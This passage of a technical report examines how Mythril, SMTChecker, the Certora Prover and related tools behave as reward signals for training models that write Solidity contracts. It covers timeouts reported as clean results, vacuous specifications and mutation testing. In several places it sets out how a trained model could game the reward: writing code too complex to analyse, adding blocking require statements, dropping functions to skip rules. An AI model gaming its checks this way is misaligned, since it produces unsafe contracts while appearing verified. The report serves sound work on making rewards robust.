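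- Multiplying two unknown 256-bit numbers creates very difficult conditions. A constant factor helps. HackerNoon describes an old token contract that multiplies the number of tokens by 10¹⁸ to get the price. Mythril found a number so large that the result wrapped around to zero, which made the tokens free. But if a lending contract multiplies an unknown deposit by an unknown price, the solver may well need more than ten seconds, and a module that gets no answer has no attack to report.
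- A call to an unknown contract can return anything, so both sides of every branch that depends on the result stay open. A tool that also models callbacks has to consider that the other contract might call any public function.

### Five endings that look clean

When Mythril reaches its time limit, it stops and prints the issues found so far, according to its guide. If there are none, the list is empty. In 2018, a user complained on GitHub that a run that had hit its time or depth limit returned `{"error": null, "issues": [], "success": true}`, the same output as a complete search that found nothing. The GitHub issue is preserved on Lightrun as *Timeout and max-depth results*. A developer closed it in 2019, saying that later changes should have resolved the problem.

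The exit status, the number a program returns to the script that started it, still doesn't show whether the search finished or ran out of time. Zero usually means success. In Mythril's published code, the status depends only on whether the list of issues is empty, and even a run that ends in an error returns zero.

| How the run ended | Issues listed | Exit status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete search, nothing found | None | 0 |
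| Time ran out before Mythril found anything | None | 0 |
| Mythril could not create the contract | None | 0 |
| The source did not compile | None | 0 |
| Another error stopped the analysis | None | 0 |
| At least one issue found | One or more | 1 |

With JSON output, the two error cases set `success` to false, but a script that only counts issues would ignore this. MixBytes shows an even more misleading result for a contract that Mythril could not create. Mythril warned that no contract had been created, then printed "The analysis was completed successfully. No issues were detected."

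A model could get a clean report without writing a deployable contract. When a user asked on GitHub in 2024 about several very quick clean reports, a maintainer replied that the files were probably interfaces or abstract contracts. These compile but contain no code to run. If a file has several contracts, Mythril analyses only the last one the compiler outputs unless the user names another, so a harmless contract in that position would give the whole file a clean report. The reward script should therefore name the contract and check that it has bytecode and that Mythril managed to create the contract.

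Timeouts are harder to deal with because they occur even on code that was not written to exploit the tool. Suppose a model can write contracts in a simple style or a complicated one, and 60% of its contracts are sound in either style. Mythril finishes analysing 90% of the simple ones and 30% of the complicated ones. Assume it correctly judges every contract it finishes and reports no issues in the rest. If a contract gets a reward of 1 when Mythril reports no issues and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.64 for simple contracts and 0.88 for complicated ones. Training would push the model towards the complicated style, although it is no safer. None of the generators described earlier was trained on Mythril's results, so this is a prediction.

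### How often the search is unfinished

*SAILFISH* (2021) ran Mythril on 89,853 contracts with a limit of 20 minutes each. Mythril timed out on 66.84% of those it could process. Generated contracts are usually short, but this may not help much, because even contracts under 500 lines took 15 minutes on average.

Di Angelo, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode*, recorded timeouts on only 1.1% of 248,328 contracts. Their limit was longer, at 30 minutes, but most of the difference probably comes from how they counted. They set Mythril to stop shortly before that limit, so a search that was cut short still counted as a normal finish. Mythril reported nothing on 112,510 contracts, and only 3% of those runs were marked as failed. These figures don't show how many of the other clean reports came from a complete search. A reward script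 built the same way would also fail to separate complete searches from unfinished ones.

*SAILFISH* also inspected by hand 750 contracts that Mythril and four other tools had all analysed without a timeout or error. Mythril found only 7 of the 26 reentrant ones. The paper attributes the 19 misses to searches that were incomplete when time ran out, even though it had counted these runs as finished.

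A newer version, 0.24.7, did no better when Abdelaziz and colleagues gave it up to 15 minutes per contract. It missed 80% of 95 reentrant contracts and took 12 minutes on average, while Slither missed about 1% and took 1.3 seconds. The comparison favors Slither because they labelled a contract as reentrant if it made a payment before updating its records, which is close to the pattern Slither looks for. They don't report how many of Mythril's runs reached the time limit.

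Mythril rarely finishes within a two-minute limit. *Building Reuse-Sensitive Control Flow Graphs (CFGs) for EVM Bytecode* (2025) used it only to map the possible routes through the 10,000 busiest contracts, and Mythril timed out on 94.48% of them.

*Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* tested Mythril on 23 small contracts. Several simple banks much like the vault took between 15 and 75 seconds. Others took 10 to 25 minutes, and Mythril spent 35 minutes on one contract without reporting its bug. The researchers had switched on only the relevant detection modules to save time.

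### What it would cost

Consider a modest GRPO run with 1,200 prompts, 8 candidates per prompt and 5 passes over the data (epochs):

1,200 × 8 × 5 = 48,000 runs

At an assumed five minutes per contract, this takes 240,000 minutes, or 4,000 processor-hours, which is about two and a half days on 64 processors. Five minutes is less than di Angelo and colleagues' average of 670 seconds, which would bring the total to 8,900 processor-hours. Slither, at 1.3 seconds per contract, would take about 18 processor-hours.

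More processors can't remove all of the delay, because GRPO has to score a whole group before it can compute the advantages. With 30 prompts per training step, the run has 200 steps. If at least one candidate in each step uses the full five minutes, the waits add up to almost 17 hours, unless the model works on the next batch in the meantime.

Caching Mythril's results helps if candidates repeat. Changing a comment alters the bytecode slightly, because the compiler adds a fingerprint of the source file. Di Angelo and colleagues removed this data from deployed contracts, and the number of distinct programs fell by 29%. A reward script can do the same and run Mythril once for each group of candidates whose remaining code is identical.

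### Scoring an unfinished search

The obvious remedy is to record an unfinished search as inconclusive and not as a pass. The script needs its own clock for this, and it must also check whether Mythril hit any of its other limits. It then has to give the inconclusive result some value *c* between 0 and 1. If *s* is the share of sound contracts and *q* the share of runs that finish, the average reward under the same assumptions as before is

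s × q + c × (1 − q)

| Reward for an inconclusive run | Simple style (*q* = 0.9) | Complicated style (*q* = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

When *c* equals *s*, neither style has an advantage. A higher *c* favours code that is slow to analyse, while a lower *c* favours code that is quick to analyse. The lower value could push the model towards over-restricted contracts, because ten `require` statements take much less computation to search than ten `if` statements. However, *s* is unknown, differs between prompts and changes during training. Even with the right *c*, a model that could distinguish its sound contracts from its faulty ones would gain by making only the faulty ones slow to analyse. Leaving inconclusive candidates out of the group avoids the need to choose *c*, but then the model learns nothing from the contracts that are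 hardest to analyse.

Another remedy is to give credit only for code that the search has explored. Manticore, an older tool, covered an average of 66% of the code in up to 90 minutes per contract, with results from 0% to 100% (*Manticore*, 2019). Such percentages are hard to interpret because much of a contract's code may be unreachable. *SseRex* (2026) reports an average coverage of 33% for a tool that analyses contracts on Solana, another blockchain. But in 239 contracts where the tool had covered every relevant path, an average of 84.6% of the code was unreachable, much of it from imported libraries. A score based on raw coverage would penalise contracts for using libraries, and a model could raise it by adding a lot of simple code that does nothing useful.

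A search can also reach full coverage without exploring every path. Two paths cover both sides of all ten `if` statements, one where every condition is true and one where every condition is false. The other 1,022 paths remain unexplored, and a bug that needs a particular combination of conditions may be on one of them.

A limit on complexity would stop the model from writing contracts that Mythril can't finish analyzing. Lines of code are a poor measure of complexity, since *SAILFISH* found that short contracts took almost as long to analyze as long ones. A cap on branches, loops and external calls is better, but it also rules out contracts that need more of them than the cap allows. A model could get around the cap by moving logic into another contract, which Mythril may treat as unknown.

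The analyser can limit its own work instead. *Universal Scalability in Declarative Program Analysis* (2025) restricted the number of combinations that a different contract analyser examines. Failures from lack of time or memory fell from 57 to 7 out of 744 contracts, while code coverage dropped only from 93.5% to 92.9%. This is promising for a reward, but coverage doesn't measure which combinations the analyser skipped, and a model might learn to write contracts whose faults appear only in those combinations.

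Longer runs on a random sample could check the other remedies. Giving 1% of the 48,000 candidates an hour each would take at most 480 hours, and the results would help estimate *c*. The runs would be a weak deterrent, because if a faulty contract receives a reward of 1 whenever it is left out of the sample, the penalty for being caught would have to be 99 to cancel the expected gain. More time may also not be enough, since Mythril ran for an hour on both The DAO's contract and the repaired version without finishing either.

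### Newer tools

hevm and Halmos, both of which *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) cites, can run tests written for Foundry with symbols in place of random inputs. They can therefore check the vault's solvency directly, where Mythril looks for a suspicious order of operations. hevm's documentation says that it marks a result as indeterminate and prints a warning when the solver runs out of time, which is what a reward script needs. By default it gives the solver 300 seconds and returns to the same branching point up to five times, according to its source code on Hackage.

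hevm also has an option to assume that no reentrancy will occur. The documentation says that some contracts currently need this for a full search. A developer who turned it on to reduce timeouts would get more conclusive results, but the drainable vault would pass.

YulTracer, the tool introduced in *Open-World Assertion Checking*, does model callbacks. It tries every sequence of calls an attacker could make within set bounds, using a short list of concrete numbers instead of symbols. It found the bug in all 23 vulnerable contracts and raised no false alarms on the repaired ones, which took 17 seconds on average to check. However, the researchers chose the bounds and read each contract to find special numbers the search would need. In a training run, a program would have to do both for every new contract. On The DAO, YulTracer found the attack in 0.6 seconds, but its search of the repaired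 version had not finished after an hour.

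## What do SMTChecker and the Certora Prover prove?

SMTChecker and the Certora Prover try to prove that a property holds in every execution allowed by the tool's model of Solidity, including sequences of a million calls that no search would reach. Fuzzing and symbolic execution check only the calls and paths they have tried. The value of a proof depends on the property specified and on what the model leaves out.

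### The vault's solvency by induction

Let B be the ether the vault holds and L the sum of the balances in its ledger, so that solvency means B ≥ L. To prove this for every sequence of calls, it is enough to show that the invariant is true after construction, and that every function which starts with it true also ends with it true. Such an invariant is called inductive. For the repaired vault, the argument goes like this:

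1. After construction, L is 0, and B can't be negative.
2. A deposit of v raises both sides, and B + v ≥ L + v.
3. A withdrawal of b lowers both sides, and B − b ≥ L − b.
4. Ether that someone forces into the vault raises only B.

Step 3 needs more care because the payment runs the receiver's code. In the repaired vault, the ledger has already fallen to L − b when the ether leaves, so the invariant holds. Any function the receiver calls starts with a solvent vault and leaves it solvent. In the original vault, the callback starts with B − b ether against debts of L. If B and L were equal before the payment, the vault is now short by b, and the argument doesn't cover a function that starts in that state. A prover that ignored callbacks would subtract b from B and then from L, and wrongly report that the original vault is solvent.

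The vault with the checked subtraction is also short by b during the payment, but it is safe. The proof uses a different induction hypothesis, that no completed call lowers the surplus B − L. The payment lowers the surplus by b, the calls nested inside it don't lower it further (by the induction hypothesis), and the subtraction raises it by b. In the original vault, the last line raises the surplus only by the amount left in the caller's ledger entry. After a nested withdrawal, that amount is zero, so the surplus ends b lower than it started.

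### SMTChecker

SMTChecker has been part of the Solidity compiler since 2019, according to *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024), which calls it SolCMC. When it tries to prove an assertion, it assumes that the conditions in `require` statements hold. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* describes two engines. One, the bounded model checker, examines each function by itself, which is quick but produces false alarms about states that the contract's other functions would never allow.

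The stronger engine uses constrained Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, so does this one". It models the contract's whole life as a loop in which anyone can call any public function, any number of times. If R(B, L) means that the vault can reach a state with those totals, the rules for the repaired vault are roughly:

- R(B, 0) for every B ≥ 0
- if R(B, L) and v ≥ 0, then R(B + v, L + v)
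- if R(B, L) and 0 ≤ b ≤ L, then R(B − b, L − b)

The solver looks for a formula that satisfies every rule and excludes all states with B < L. The formula B ≥ L does both, so the solver can find an inductive invariant without a user's help. SMTChecker can also print the invariants it found. *Accurate Smart Contract Verification through Direct Modelling* suggests that developers use these to confirm that their code does what they intended. For the vault that takes deposits without recording them, the invariant that the ledger is always empty would help a developer notice the mistake.

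Without any assertions, SMTChecker looks for division by zero, array accesses out of bounds, removal from an empty array, conditions that never vary, code that can't run, and transfers the contract can't afford. (The Horn-clause engine has checked the last of these only since 2024, according to the Solidity Team's *Solidity 0.8.26 Release Announcement* (2024).) It has skipped overflow and underflow by default since version 0.8.7. None of these checks concerns solvency, so the drainable vault needs an assertion before SMTChecker has anything relevant to prove. Solidity can't add up a mapping, so the assertion needs a counter:

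```solidity
uint256 total;  // sum of all entries in balances

function solvent() public view {
    assert(address(this).balance >= total);
}
```

The counter `total` must equal the sum of the ledger's entries. In the fuzzing example, an attack with one callback left the drainable vault with 2 ether while it owed Alice 3. If the vault lowered `total` by each amount it paid, `total` would also fall from 4 to 2, and the assertion would hold. Instead, each time the vault sets the attacker's entry to zero, it must subtract the entry's previous value from `total`. That value is 1 the first time and 0 the second, so `total` ends at 3 and the assertion fails.

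SMTChecker can find this attack because it treats every external call as a call to unknown code, which may call back. In an example from Ethereum's *smtchecker and synthesis of external functions* (2021), a contract calls an unknown contract and then asserts that its own variable `x` hasn't changed. SMTChecker proves that no callback can change `x` if a lock protects every function that writes it. If one of those functions lacks the lock, SMTChecker reports the exact callback that breaks the assertion.

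The vault with the checked subtraction will probably fail this test even though it is harmless. Since `solvent` is public, a receiver can call it during the payment, when the vault is short of money. Moving the assertion where only a completed transaction can reach it would avoid the false alarm, but the solver would then need the argument about the surplus.

SMTChecker doesn't fully support inline assembly, and it treats an unsupported block as if it could do more than it really does. Its proofs should therefore still hold, but correct code may become impossible to prove. As a reward, SMTChecker would therefore mostly discourage assembly, whereas Slither can encourage it because assembly can prevent Slither from detecting a bug.

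SMTChecker classifies each assertion as safe, violated or possibly violated. The last means that the solver could neither prove nor refute the assertion. By default, SMTChecker merges all unproved checks into one message with a count, and it gives the number of proved checks in a separate message. A script that only counted messages would confuse proved checks with unproved ones. Solidity's manual also warns that some combinations of engine and solver make SMTChecker do nothing. As with Mythril, the script should look for positive evidence that the analysis ran.

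### The Certora Prover

The security firm Certora calls its specification language the Certora Verification Language (CVL). Users write properties in it as invariants or as rules about particular calls. According to Certora's *CLI Options*, the command `certoraRun` compiles the contract and sends the job to Certora's servers. The Prover translates the bytecode and the rule into a logical formula and asks solvers whether any execution breaks the rule. This rule requires that a withdrawal never costs the vault more than it owed the caller:

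```
rule withdrawalCostsNoMoreThanOwed {
    env e;  // any caller, at any time
    mathint owed = balances(e, e.msg.sender);
    mathint held = nativeBalances[currentContract];
    withdrawAll(e);
    assert nativeBalances[currentContract] >= held - owed;
}
```

The rule starts from arbitrary values for all variables, which Certora calls *havoc*. Some of these starting states could never occur in a real contract, and users exclude them with `require` statements or with invariants they have already proved. A call such as `withdrawAll(e)` covers only withdrawals that succeed. To include those that revert, users write `withdrawAll@withrevert(e)` and then check whether the call reverted.

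`withdrawAll` pays an address whose code the Prover doesn't have, so the Prover replaces the call with a summary, a simpler stand-in for what the unknown code might do. Certora's *The Methods Block* describes two relevant summaries. `HAVOC_ALL` lets the receiver change anything, including the vault's storage and ether. `HAVOC_ECF` assumes that the receiver doesn't call back, so the receiver can't change the vault's storage or take more ether than the payment. The table shows the result that the rule above should give under each summary, inferred from these definitions.

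| Version of `withdrawAll` | `HAVOC_ECF` | `HAVOC_ALL` | Is the vault good? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays, then sets the balance to zero | Verified | Rejected | No |
| Pays, then subtracts with an underflow check | Verified | Rejected | Yes |
| Updates the ledger, then pays | Verified | Rejected | Yes |
| Always reverts | Verified | Verified | No |

The drainable vault passes under the convenient assumption. Under the safe one, `HAVOC_ALL`, only the vault that never pays out passes, because it has no successful withdrawals for the rule to check. `HAVOC_ALL` is too strict because it lets the receiver change the vault's state arbitrarily, while a real receiver can change it only by calling the vault's functions. SMTChecker can reason about unknown code in that much detail, but Certora says the Prover can't yet.

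By default, the Prover uses a summary called `AUTO`, which depends on the type of call. For a payment, `AUTO` seems to assume that no callback occurs. Bartoletti and colleagues tested a contract that calls an arbitrary address and has a separate function that changes a variable. The called address can call that function, but the Prover reported that the variable always keeps its value.

*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) gives an example closer to the vault. A bank updates its ledger before paying, and the property to check is that a withdrawal leaves other users' balances unchanged. The property is false, because the receiver can have a helper contract make a deposit during the payment. The Prover reported that it held. SMTChecker returned no answer with the Z3 solver and correctly reported the property false with Eldarica. But nobody loses money here, so a reward based on this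 property would penalize a sound bank whenever the tool was right. The rule above has a similar flaw, since a helper with its own deposit could withdraw it during the payment. Solvency is a better target than a rule about a single call, because honest callbacks don't break it.

### A setting that weakens the result

Suppose the vault also has a function that pays a list of users, with one mistake:

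```solidity
function payAll(address[] calldata users) public {
    uint256 amount;
    for (uint256 i = 0; i < users.length; i++) {
        amount += balances[users[i]];  // should be =
        balances[users[i]] = 0;
        (bool ok, ) = users[i].call{value: amount}("");
        require(ok);
    }
}
```

The first user gets the right sum. The second gets their own money plus the first user's, and the vault becomes insolvent.

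The Prover replaces a loop with copies of its body. If it can't determine the number of iterations, it makes only one copy by default, according to Certora's *Loop Unrolling*. Certora's *Understanding gaps between high and low level code* explains that the Prover then checks whether the copies were enough, unless `--optimistic_loop` is set. This check fails here for any list of two or more users. With the option set, the Prover assumes that the copies were enough. It therefore considers only lists with at most one user, for which `payAll` is correct, and a solvency proof can succeed despite the bug.

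Neither choice makes a good reward. With the check on, the correct version of `payAll` also fails, so training would push the model away from loops. With the optimistic setting, any bug that first appears in the second repetition is not penalized. Allowing three or four copies catches this bug, but each extra copy gives the solver more paths to check, and the assumption about longer lists remains.

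SMTChecker has a comparable setting for external calls, a "trusted" mode that assumes the called address contains the contract named in the source. This makes more properties provable, but Solidity's manual includes an example in which SMTChecker, in this mode, accepts an assertion that would fail in practice.

### What "verified" takes for granted

The two tools model the same contract differently, so the same word in their reports can mean different things.

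| Modelling choice | SMTChecker (Horn clauses) | Certora Prover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to unknown code | Can do anything, including call back | Depend on the summary |
| Loops | Any number of repetitions | A fixed number, by default one |
| Ether forced into the contract | Possible at each new transaction | Not considered when checking invariants |
| Gas costs | Ignored | Ignored |
| Starting state | Reachable from deployment | Any state the specification permits |

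A proof that ignores gas can't rule out a `payAll` that needs too much gas to run once the list is long. The treatment of forced ether matters when a property requires an exact balance. Bartoletti and colleagues wrote a contract that stores its initial balance and then does nothing, and the Prover verified that the balance would never change, although anyone could force ether into the contract. SMTChecker made a similar mistake with ether that arrives during a lock-protected call. According to Solidity's manual, SMTChecker's model lets a balance grow at the start of each transaction, which wouldn't cover that case.

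A proof also relies on the tool being free of bugs. The changelog for Solidity 0.8.30 (2025) lists a fix for incorrect SMTChecker results when the user analyses only some of the contracts in a file. A reward script would probably restrict the analysis this way to exclude a model's helper contracts.

Some assumptions don't appear in the final report. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) compared two of Certora's published audits with answers from GPT-5. In 12 cases, Certora and GPT-5 disagreed because the formal rule didn't match its English description. In six others, Certora had verified a modified contract with delegate calls switched off, which the researchers discovered only by inspecting the run.

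### How often the tools answer, and how often they are right

The same study contains the largest test of both provers. The researchers took five types of contract, from a simple bank to a lending protocol, and wrote variants of each with planted bugs or altered behaviour. They wrote the properties in English, worked out by hand whether each variant satisfied them, and translated as many properties as they could into each tool's language.

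| Out of 667 tasks | SMTChecker | Certora Prover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property could be expressed | 254 | 494 |
| Definite answer | 206 | 489 |
| "Holds", correctly | 72 | 196 |
| "Holds", wrongly | 14 | 58 |
| "Violated", correctly | 95 | 179 |
| "Violated", wrongly | 25 | 56 |

SMTChecker gave a definite answer for 31% of the tasks and the Prover for 73%. SMTChecker did best on the bank contract, where it answered 62% of the tasks. It answered 18% for a contract that divides payments among shareholders, which involves loops and division, and none for the lending protocol. The Prover answered 77% of the lending tasks and ran out of time on about 5% of those it could express.

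Although both tools are meant to prove properties, 16% of SMTChecker's "holds" answers were wrong, as were 23% of the Prover's. In the 2024 benchmark of 323 tasks, Bartoletti and colleagues had found far fewer false proofs, with 7 out of 104 for the Prover and 2 out of 88 for SMTChecker with Z3. But 65 of the Prover's 159 "violated" answers were false alarms, a much larger share than in the later study. The tasks differ, which may explain all the differences in the results. The way the researchers prepared the later specifications could also have contributed, because they kept adding assumptions to rule out false alarms, and such assumptions can also rule out real bugs.

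A larger share of proofs would be wrong if fewer candidates were sound. If a tenth of a model's candidates satisfied a property, and the tools accepted good and bad candidates at the rates in the 2025 study, about 60% of the contracts that SMTChecker approved and about 74% of those that the Prover approved would violate the property. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the researchers planted subtle bugs and most generated bugs should be easier to catch. The tools should also do better on a simple property such as solvency, in a contract as small as the vault.

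Violation reports need checking too. SMTChecker produced a concrete counterexample for only a small fraction of its violations, and the Prover's counterexamples may start from a state the contract can't reach. When a report includes a sequence of calls, the reward script can replay them in Foundry, which confirms the violation if the property breaks.

On the 494 tasks that CVL could express, GPT-5 answered 91% correctly from the English description alone, compared with 77% for the Prover. But its answers aren't proofs, and a generator trained against it might learn to write contracts that GPT-5 wrongly classifies as correct. Neuroforger partly solves this problem by having GPT-5 fill in the missing parts of a test, such as an attacker's contract and its transactions, and then running the test in Foundry. A successful test proves the violation, so nobody has to trust the model. If no test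 succeeds, the tool returns "true?".

### The cost of using a prover as a reward

None of the generators described earlier used either prover in training or selection. Running time isn't necessarily the obstacle. SMTChecker's default limit is a few seconds per query, measured by the solver's work instead of clock time, so a busy machine shouldn't change the result. If a contract needs ten queries of five seconds each, the 48,000 runs of the earlier GRPO example would take about 670 processor-hours, compared with 18 for Slither and an estimated 4,000 for Mythril. In the 2024 benchmark, SMTChecker's trusted mode took about eight minutes on a contract of a few lines, while the default mode took a few seconds. The Prover needs either Certora's servers or a local installation that can keep up with the training run.

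Writing the specification is the larger burden. In the 2025 study, a tool often failed to verify a true property even when the first specification expressed it faithfully. The specification then had to exclude impossible cases, such as a contract calling itself when its code never does, or supply extra invariants as hints. A reward designer can't do this for every candidate, so one specification has to serve the whole group, but a hint may suit only one design. The repaired vault needs only the simple invariant, while the vault with the checked subtraction needs the argument about the surplus. A reward that supplied only the simple invariant would favour the repaired vault, although both designs are correct.

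Whether SMTChecker can prove a property also depends on how the code is written. Its developers proved an assertion in Ethereum's staking deposit contract in 22 seconds, but only after replacing `(size & 1) == 1` with `(size % 2) == 1`. Both test whether a number is odd, so training a model to prefer the second form would be harmless. The manual also suggests adding `require` statements to give the solver more information, which is riskier when proofs are rewarded. An auditor would add only conditions that already hold, whereas a model could get a proof by adding conditions that block legitimate users.

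Neither language makes it easy to penalise this. A CVL rule that required every withdrawal to succeed would fail for a correct vault, because a receiving contract can reject the ether. A CVL rule can instead check that at least one successful execution exists, but this is too lenient. Bartoletti and colleagues show that a contract whose owner can freeze everyone's funds passes, because a withdrawal works before the owner freezes them. The handler that records what each user should receive remains the better test of whether the vault pays.

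The prompt must also fix the function names and arguments, or the rules won't match the generated code. CVL lets users mark a function as `optional`, and if the contract lacks that function, the Prover skips every rule that mentions it. This helps when checking many tokens against one specification. But if the result is used as a reward, a model could avoid a difficult rule by leaving out the function, so the script should require every function in the prompt and count a skipped rule as a failure.

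## When does a successful proof say nothing about the contract?

A prover that makes no mistakes can still approve a useless contract, because it checks only the rules that someone wrote. A rule is vacuous if no execution meets its assumptions, in which case it passes whatever the contract does. A weak specification does exclude some contracts, but it also accepts contracts that don't do what the user asked. The following withdrawal function, which clears the caller's ledger entry and keeps the ether, can get through both ways:

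```solidity
function withdrawAll() public {
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

### Two rules that accept it

Suppose someone writes this rule for the Certora Prover:

```
rule depositThenWithdraw {
    env e;
    require e.msg.value > 0;
    mathint held = nativeBalances[e.msg.sender];
    deposit(e);
    withdrawAll(e);
    assert nativeBalances[e.msg.sender] >= held;
}
```

The rule is meant to check that a user who deposits ether and then withdraws ends up with at least as much as before. But both calls use the same environment `e`, which includes the amount of ether sent. `withdrawAll` isn't marked `payable`, so it reverts if any ether comes with the call, and this rule always sends some. No execution reaches the assertion, so the rule is vacuous and the vault that keeps the money passes. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes the same mistake in a rule about a deposit followed by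 a transfer. By default, the Prover marks vacuous rules as verified, according to Certora's *Vacuity*. Giving the withdrawal its own environment, with the same caller and no ether, repairs the rule, which then rejects this vault.

The next rule is not vacuous:

```
rule withdrawalClearsEntry {
    env e;
    withdrawAll(e);
    assert balances(e, e.msg.sender) == 0;
}
```

The rule would reject a vault that pays users but doesn't clear their entries. The vault that keeps the money passes because the rule doesn't require a payment. That vault is also solvent, so adding the solvency invariant wouldn't catch the problem.

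*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write such specifications. The models wrote specifications and proofs for Rust programs, and the Verus prover checked them. A Verus specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. The researchers flagged a specification if Verus could prove that its precondition was always false or its postcondition always true. They also tested it on known right and wrong outputs and compared it with a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the results that Verus had accepted passed all three checks.

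In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the right length but didn't require the list to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would satisfy it. The 42.3% is a strict measure, though, because the comparison flags a specification whenever Verus fails to prove that it matches the reference, even if it does.

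### What the sanity checks catch

The Prover's `--rule_sanity` option checks for rules that pass for the wrong reasons. It is off by default. The `basic` level runs the first two checks in this table, and `advanced` runs all five.

| Check | What it reports | Example for the vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuity | No execution reaches the end of the rule | `depositThenWithdraw` above |
| Trivial invariant | The invariant holds in every state, reachable or not | Every ledger entry is at least zero |
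| Assertion tautology | The assertion is true even without the rule's assumptions | The vault's ether is at least zero |
| Assertion structure | A simpler assertion would also pass | After `withdrawAll`, "if the call included ether, then ..." |
| Redundant requirement | An assumption excludes nothing new | Requiring a deposit above 3, then above 2 |

Certora recommends starting with `basic`, because `advanced` flags some rules that are fine. `withdrawalClearsEntry` covers too little, but none of the five checks would flag it, because some executions reach its end and its assertion can fail.

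An audit uses vacuity checks to find mistakes in the rules for a fixed contract. Training applies the same rules to many candidate contracts, and a rule that is sound for one can be vacuous for another, such as the vault whose withdrawals always revert. A reward should therefore run the vacuity check on every candidate and treat a failed check as a failed rule. This takes extra solver time and catches only candidates that never allow a withdrawal. A vault that pays out balances of exactly 1 wei (the smallest unit of ether) and rejects all other withdrawals would still pass, because the check requires only one successful execution.

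SMTChecker has no equivalent among the options described earlier, but its warnings about unreachable code and conditions that are always true or always false may reveal some contradictory assumptions.

### Twenty planted bugs

Mutation testing measures how much a specification excludes. A program makes small changes to a correct contract, and the prover checks each changed version, called a mutant, against the specification. If a mutant fails, the specification has caught, or "killed", it. Certora's *Gambit* describes a tool that makes mutants for Solidity, for example by swapping operators, replacing the condition in a `require` statement or deleting an expression. The command `certoraMutate` then runs the Prover on each mutant and also accepts handwritten ones.

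This example uses the repaired vault with two added checks, `require(msg.value > 0)` in `deposit` and `require(amount > 0)` in `withdrawAll`. The table below, worked out by hand, covers 20 mutants of this vault. Eighteen use kinds of changes on Gambit's list. The other two need to be written by hand, because nothing on that list reorders statements or adds a condition.

The specification grows from left to right, starting with solvency. The next column adds the rules that a successful deposit raises the user's entry by exactly the amount sent and that a successful withdrawal pays exactly what the entry held. Both rules concern positive amounts and users with plain accounts, which always accept ether. The last column also counts a failed vacuity check as a catch. The results are for a prover that makes no mistakes and takes callbacks into account.

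| Effect of the change | Mutants | Solvency | With exact amounts | With vacuity check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users can take more than they own (one is the reentrancy bug, by hand) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deposits enter the ledger as 0 or 1 wei | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No user with a plain account can deposit, or none can withdraw | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A failed payment still clears the user's entry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
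| Withdrawals of 1 ether or more revert (by hand) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty deposits or empty withdrawals succeed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `> 0` becomes `!= 0` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 7 | 14 |

Solvency alone catches 4 of the 20, so it is very weak as a complete specification for a vault. Half of the final 14 catches depend on the vacuity check.

The final score is 14 out of 20, or 70%, but no specification could catch all 20. The last two mutants behave exactly like the original, because an unsigned integer can't be negative and `> 0` is therefore the same as `!= 0`. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) uses this change as an example of a harmless mutant. Excluding these equivalent mutants, the score is 14 out of 18, or 78%. Whether the two that accept empty calls are faulty depends on what the user asked for. If they aren't, excluding them too makes the score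 14 out of 16, or 88%. According to Certora's *Using Gambit with the Prover*, the coverage figure divides by all mutants tested, which gives the lowest of the three scores, 70%.

The score also depends on which bugs the mutants contain. Seven of these 20 stop plain accounts from using the vault at all, and only one has the reentrancy bug. A specification that missed just the reentrancy bug would still score 65%. It makes more sense to choose a few mutants that the specification must catch and to read the survivors than to aim for a percentage. Here the survivors point to two real gaps. A user whose contract rejects the ether can lose their balance, and large depositors can't withdraw.

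Reading surviving mutants takes time. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants. The researchers spent eight hours on 284 survivors from 24 of the programs. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original programs, 50 remained unclear, and the other 77 all came from five weak specifications. One of these, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a function that did nothing would pass.

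The computing time is manageable if the trainer tests each specification once, before training. Trail of Bits calculates that 1,000 mutants take 83 hours with a five-minute test suite, so 20 mutants would take less than two hours.

### Who writes the specification?

A trainer can write a fixed specification for each prompt and keep it hidden from the generator. The generator then can't weaken the specification or copy parts of the answer from it, but it can still find gaps by trial and error during training. Writing the specifications is also slow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 entry-level programs. At that rate, the 1,200 prompts in the earlier GRPO example would take 5,280 hours, although many vaults and tokens could share most of their rules.

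A second model could do this work. In *PropertyGPT*, by Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 wrote properties for Solidity contracts by adapting ones from a library of 623 that experts had written for Certora's audits. For each function to be checked, the system looked up similar code in the library and gave GPT-4 the matching properties. GPT-4 then got up to nine attempts to fix compilation errors, which raised the share of usable properties from 63% to 87%.

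Liu and colleagues held back 90 of the expert properties as a test. The system reproduced 80% of them, and 64% of the properties it wrote matched one of the experts'. In one project, though, 11 of the 16 unmatched properties were true of the contract, and the experts had not written them down. The system did worst on OpenZeppelin, a widely used library, where it reproduced only one property in ten, apparently because no other project in its collection had similar code.

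The properties also revealed 9 of 13 published vulnerabilities, of which Slither found one and Mythril three. They revealed 17 of 24 past attacks as well, but Liu and colleagues had chosen those 24 from a set of 60. The attacks they left out included 11 reentrancy attacks, which they considered easy to prevent with a lock, and 8 price manipulations, which they thought simple invariants might not catch. The result therefore doesn't show whether the system would write a property that rejects the drainable vault.

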